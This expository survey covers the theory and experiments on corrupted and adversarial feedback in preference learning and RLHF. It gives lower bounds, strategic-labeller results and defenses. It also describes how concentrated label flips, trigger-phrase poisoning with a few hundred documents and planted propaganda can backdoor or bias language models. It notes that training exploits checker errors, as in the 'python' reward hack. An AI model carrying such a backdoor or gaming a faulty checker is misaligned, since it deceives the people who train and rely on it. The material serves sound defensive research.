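An adversary that can falsify a large enough fixed share of the labels can hide which of two options people prefer. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. An adversary that inspects the labels can produce a tie by flipping 20% of all labels from A to B. An adversary that replaces labels blindly writes B on every label it controls, so a tie requires 0.7(1 − ε) = 0.5, or ε = 2/7 ≈ 29%. If 70% instead prefer B, the reverse attack produces the same tie, so more labels do not help the learner tell the two cases apart.

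| Share who prefer A | Inspected flips for a tie | Blind replacement for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 20% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 40% | 44.4% |

As with two arms, confirming the preference is harder than guessing it correctly. If 70% truly prefer A, the learner can be sure of confirming that the majority prefers A only when the adversary controls a small enough share of the labels. That share must be less than 10% if the adversary can inspect labels before choosing which to change, or less than 1/6 if it replaces them blindly.

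Random errors do much less harm than adversarial ones. If each label is flipped at random with probability q, the majority stays the same for any q below one half, although the margin shrinks. With 20% random flips, a 70% majority becomes 62%, and the learner needs about three times as many labels. Experiments with random flips are therefore weak evidence of resistance to an adversary that flips the same share.

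These percentages are shares of the labels for one pair. If comparisons of A and B make up 5% of a data set, an inspecting adversary can produce the tie by flipping 1% of all labels. If scores link A and B to other options, comparisons with those options can make this harder, because the adversary may have to falsify those labels too.

### Policies learned from a fixed set of comparisons

In offline preference learning, the learner receives a fixed set of labeled response pairs and must choose a policy. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* allows an adversary to inspect the data and alter a fraction ε of the pairs, including the responses themselves. The paper calls this Huber contamination, though that term usually means replacement without seeing the data. Its algorithms estimate the rewards by repeatedly setting aside the fraction ε of labels that fit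 worst and refitting to the rest. When the data cover some directions poorly, the algorithms choose a policy that does well even under the least favorable rewards consistent with the data.

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, study blind replacement of labels only. They prove that with unlimited data an existing algorithm falls short of a target policy by at most order M·ε, where M measures how poorly the data cover that policy. Earlier analysis had given M·√ε. If a privacy mechanism also flips 25% of the labels at random, the ε term keeps its order when the flips come after the contamination, but doubles when they come before it, because the flips have already halved every margin.

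A two-response example shows that a loss of order ε is the best possible here. With blind replacement at a fraction ε, the adversary can hide a logistic score difference of log(1/(1 − 2ε)), which is about 2ε. Every policy then loses at least about ε in one of the two mirror-image cases. The lower bounds that Weng and colleagues cite are for a different task, estimating a mean or a preference probability. The example does not produce the factor M, because the false labels are spread evenly by chance.

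An adversary that inspects the data can concentrate its corruption on rare comparisons, as it can in a log of rewards. With 20 responses, at least one appears in no more than a tenth of the pairs, so flipping 1% of all labels can change 10% of that response's labels. This is enough to hide whether 60% or 40% of people prefer it to the others, so any learner loses at least 0.2 in score in one of the two cases. With K responses and a fraction ε of labels flipped, the loss is at least about Kε.

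The table compares the powers of ε and leaves out factors for coverage, dimension and horizon. The guarantees against inspection come from the 2024 paper on human feedback, and the guarantee for blind replacement comes from Weng and colleagues. The lower bounds were derived above.

| Corruption | What the data must cover | Guarantee | Its value at ε = 1% | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspected | all directions of the feature space | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.09 | ε |
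| inspected | the directions in which the target policy differs | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | ε |
| inspected | the target policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 | ε |
| blind, labels only | the target policy's responses | ε | 0.01 | ε |

With full coverage, the guarantee against inspection is nearly proportional to ε for very small ε, but at ε = 1% it is hardly better than √ε. It also contains a factor, absent from the lower bound, that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors.

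The ε^(1/4) rate comes from the method of proof. The algorithm uses an existing robust learner that returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the algorithm has to approximate gradients from noisy differences between values. A robust learner that also returns gradients improves the rate to √ε, but requires a different coverage condition, and neither condition implies the other. The lower-bound argument gives only order ε, so it does not account for either of these larger rates.

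## Training AI on feedback that is partly adversarial

Companies train chatbots partly on comparisons like those in the previous section. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Other methods use AI judges or automatic checks, such as running a program against tests.

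No algorithm can recover information that the corrupted feedback does not contain, and this part of the theory applies unchanged to AI training. The common assumption that every action needs its own evidence often fails for large models, which learn from all their data together.

### When any reward may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can achieve when there is no limit on corruption. The agent moves between states and reads a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A fixed but unknown function turns a state's true reward into the reading. For example, a household robot's sensor might read 1 whenever the robot stands in the shower, either because showering is valuable or because the water has short-circuited the sensor.

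If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Take an environment where state s has true reward R(s). In its mirror image the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function produces the same readings as before.
2. The agent sees the same readings in both, so it behaves in the same way. Over t steps, its expected true rewards in the two environments add up to t.
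3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first environment. The policy that earns m there earns t − m in the mirror image, which is the most anyone can earn in it.
4. The agent's two regrets therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, and one of them is at least half of this. The worst policy's regret in the first environment is M − m, so choosing the environment where this is largest proves the theorem.

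Avoiding the shower does not help the robot. If it bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the false one.

The bound can be made exact when the agent can reach any of S states in one step. Suppose one state is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and all readings are equal. The agent can then only guess, as with one good arm among K, and loses (1 − 1/S)t on average. An agent that picks a state at random in each step loses no more than this in any environment, so no agent can guarantee a smaller loss than random guessing does.

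An agent can do badly even when few of its reward readings are false. Suppose at most two of 100 states have false readings, and the rewards are spread out so that at least half the states read above ½. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can reason correctly about the possible corruption, choose the state that then looks best, and still lose 0.99 per step, because that state's reading may be false. Picking at random among the states that read above ½, a method they call quantilisation, earns at least 0.48 per step on average, since at most two of these 50 or more states have false readings.

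### Feedback from somewhere else

The robot learns about the shower only while it is in the shower, where the sensor may be faulty. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn the reward of one state while in another. For instance, a person in the laboratory can judge a recording of the robot in the shower, and the wet sensor does not affect that judgment.

Suppose feedback is unreliable in at most q states. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote is enough because at most q reports are false and the correct ones all agree.

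If we treat labellers as the observing states, five reports are enough to settle a question when at most two labellers are dishonest. But this requires honest labellers to agree, and on many questions they split 70–30. It also requires a limit on how many labellers can be wrong together. If an answer's confident tone deceives all of them, the data look the same as if they were all right, so the impossibility result applies again.

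AI judges are particularly likely to share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much independent evidence as two.

### Two worlds that differ on hard prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, applies the two-environment method to preference labels. Prompts arrive at random, and a share α of them belong to a hard subset. The two worlds differ only in which response is better on hard prompts. In the proof, labels on these prompts favor a particular response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Here ε measures the strength of the bias, and labels on all other prompts are coin tosses. Let γ be the average loss per prompt from following the best policy for the wrong world. After n prompts, every learner's expected loss in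 one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε².

This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, with κ as the divergence per hard prompt. For α = 5% and ε = 0.1, the bound is 17% of γ after 100 prompts and 0.4% after 1,000.

Gaikwad's remedy is an oracle that identifies the hard prompts. The learner asks for labels only on those and follows the majority label. This reduces the loss to η after about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) prompts. In the example, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes about 4,600 prompts, of which 230 are hard. If the oracle recognises only half the hard prompts, the learner needs twice as many prompts.

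The lower bound also applies to a learner with the oracle, because the oracle's answers are the same in both worlds. These results therefore do not prove that a learner needs the oracle. Its clearest benefit is that the learner can skip labelling the other 95% of prompts.

Gaikwad's definition of the labels also doesn't match the proof. The definition has labels favor the truly better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The better response also changes between the worlds, so the two changes cancel and the labels have the same distribution in both. Every learner then loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds however much data it has, and knowing which prompts are hard doesn't help unless the learner also knows the direction of the bias, for example from trusted labels. The proof, however, requires the label distributions to differ between the worlds. The labels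 are then weak evidence for the truly better response, and a larger ε makes learning easier.

Both the bound and the remedy assume that prompts are independent, and that the hard subset and the strength of the bias stay fixed. They also assume that all hard prompts share a single yes-or-no answer, so a label on any one of them is evidence about all of them. In a real data set, each topic may have its own answer.

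### One percent of 100,000 labels

Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, 100 for each of 1,000 types of prompt, and honest labellers prefer the better response 70–30 on every type. An adversary controls 1% of the labels. The damage depends on how it can distribute them:

| Attack | False labels per type | Types affected | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| flips spread evenly | 1 | 1,000 | 69–31 |
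| flips concentrated to produce ties | 20 | 50 | 50–50 |
| flips concentrated to reverse the result | 40 | 25 | 30–70 |
| labels written without seeing the honest answer | about 29 | about 35 | 50–50 |

An adversary can remove all evidence about 50 types by concentrating the false labels on them, just as it can erase the least-sampled action from a log. If the false labels were spread evenly across types, they would be indistinguishable from the sampling error, which is about 4.6 labels per type.

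Assigning prompts at random prevents most of this. Suppose ten of 1,000 labellers give false labels, and each labeller judges 100 comparisons. If the dishonest labellers can choose their prompts, they can produce ties on about 35 types of prompt. With random assignment, each type gets one of their labels on average, and only about four types get five or more. Six false labels would move a type's split from 70–30 to about 66–34. Letting labellers skip prompts could undo much of this protection.

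The company can also buy trusted labels. About 30 per type are enough to distinguish a 70–30 split from a 30–70 split with an error rate of about 1%. Checking every type would take 30,000 labels, while checking only the 50 tied types would take 1,500, so it helps to know where feedback is unreliable. The company can see which types are tied, though some ties reflect real disagreement. An adversary can stay hidden by reversing 25 types instead, because reversed types look like any others.

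### Labellers with aims of their own

Labellers who are not hostile may still give false answers, for instance because they want the model to reflect their own views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, argues that labellers become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k labellers with different preferences and a learner that tries to maximise their average reward. They show that a single strategic labeller can reduce the average reward to almost zero under one existing method. In their example, the labeller disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

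A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, every such method falls short of the best policy by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, on a scale where the best average reward is about 1. Suppose each of ten labellers has a favorite option worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and all ten value a common option at 0.99. Choosing a labeller at random and following that person's wishes gives nobody a reason to lie, but it yields an average reward of only 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the common option.

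Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that both this random choice and a separate vote on each decision are strategyproof when preferences are linear in known features. Random choice also limits a malicious labeller to a 1/k chance of determining the outcome. Voting on each decision ignores how strongly people feel.

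Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by assuming that policies can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates every labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, which leaves only a small incentive to lie. With k labellers, d features and n comparisons per labeller, its loss is of order √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the possible policies. If constants are also ignored, the first term is about 0.32 for 100 labellers and ten features, and the second falls to that level only after a million comparisons per labeller.

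### How many altered samples change a language model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added to the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When they fine-tuned already trained models, the number of altered examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

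A contamination fraction explains this if one measures it only over text that contains the trigger. Honest text rarely contains the trigger, so nearly all the examples of what follows it come from the adversary, however much other text there is. Further training on clean data weakened a similar attack, though slowly.

The figure of 250 documents does not hold for every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training data, had almost no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the planted behaviour appeared on about 1% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, it appeared on 20–24% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

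Attacks without a trigger compete with honest text on the same subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often a model prefers the option that planted discussions promote. Altering 0.1% of the training text raised this rate from 55% to 74% in a model with 65 million parameters. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the effect in that model, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poisoning also changes during training, so it does not depend on model size alone.

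Even a few altered examples can matter in fine-tuning. In one test in *PoisonForge* (2026), increasing the altered examples from 10 to 20 (from 1% to 2% of the training set) raised an attack's success rate from 4.8% to 28.6%. For preference data, *PoisonBench* (2024) finds a log-linear relation between the share of altered comparisons and the attack's effect, and finds that larger models are not generally more resistant.

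### How far the worst case applies

One can read the theorems as an argument for trusted data, independent checks and unpredictable assignment of labellers. A sceptic can reply that worst-case bounds have little bearing on large models, because these models apply what they learn from one prompt to others and most errors in their feedback are not adversarial.

Experiments support the sceptic when the errors are random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that flipping 40% of the labels at random reduced a chatbot's win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%. The chatbot was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random label noise stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels.

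Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this tolerance with a bandit model of training on automatic checks. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If p is the chance that the model answers wrongly, then during training

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If the checker accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is 0.1 and p still falls to zero, only more slowly. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. Their coding experiments show the same reversal at J = 0. With a limited amount of training, however, slower learning also means a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi list final scores of about 15 or 16 at J = 0.3, compared with 21 on clean rewards.

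The formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones overall, but always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. J is 0.85, yet this kind of wrong answer is rewarded more often than a right one, so training will favor it once the model finds it. This can happen without an attacker, because training itself searches for answers that the checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

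Errors in real labels are neither purely random nor adversarial. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used data set, as possibly wrong, and argues that errors depend on the content being compared. A flagged label may also reflect honest disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers often have no real preference to report, in which case there is no clean label to measure corruption against.

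Pooling evidence across comparisons can help the learner. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model that scores each of K responses with one that estimates every pair separately. The scoring model draws on all K − 1 comparisons involving a response, and its error bound is smaller by a factor of order √K. In a simple least-squares version with ten responses and equally many labels for every pair, distorting the result for one pair changes the fitted difference between the two responses' scores by only a fifth of the distortion.

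But shared structure also spreads the effect of false labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the fact that flipping a label in a simplified linear version of DPO shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. Different sets of flips can therefore have the same total effect, and an attacker can look for the smallest such set. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* finds that this search saves the most flips when there are few features relative to the number of comparisons, which is when prompts share the most structure.

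Regret rates such as dC do not predict how a large model will perform under ordinary noise. The theorems are more informative about topics where honest data are scarce and about errors that a model can learn to exploit during training.

The evidence for the three protective measures is uneven. Trusted labels are the only general remedy once false labels have removed all evidence about a question. Some defenses need no trusted labels. Yang and colleagues remove the K comparisons whose labels could shift the gradient most, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. In their experiments, this helped most when the attack had flipped the labels of those comparisons. However, the simplest form of their guarantee is never better than the corresponding worst-case bound for undefended training. If all 100,000 comparisons in the earlier example had the same influence s, 1,000 flips could shift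 the undefended gradient by up to 0.01s, while the guarantee after removal allows 0.03s. The actual error can be smaller if the removed comparisons resemble the rest.

Extra checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent, so adding AI judges with the same weaknesses achieves little. The case for assigning labellers unpredictably rests mainly on the theorems and on arithmetic like that in the data-set example, because the experiments above did not vary who labelled what. Weng and colleagues provide some theoretical support by proving that, under blind label corruption, the loss stays proportional to the contamination fraction even when the model generates new responses during training, provided that the corruption in each round does not depend on the other samples. Assigning labellers at random does not protect against someone who plants documents on the web, because that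 person chooses both the trigger and the text that follows it.
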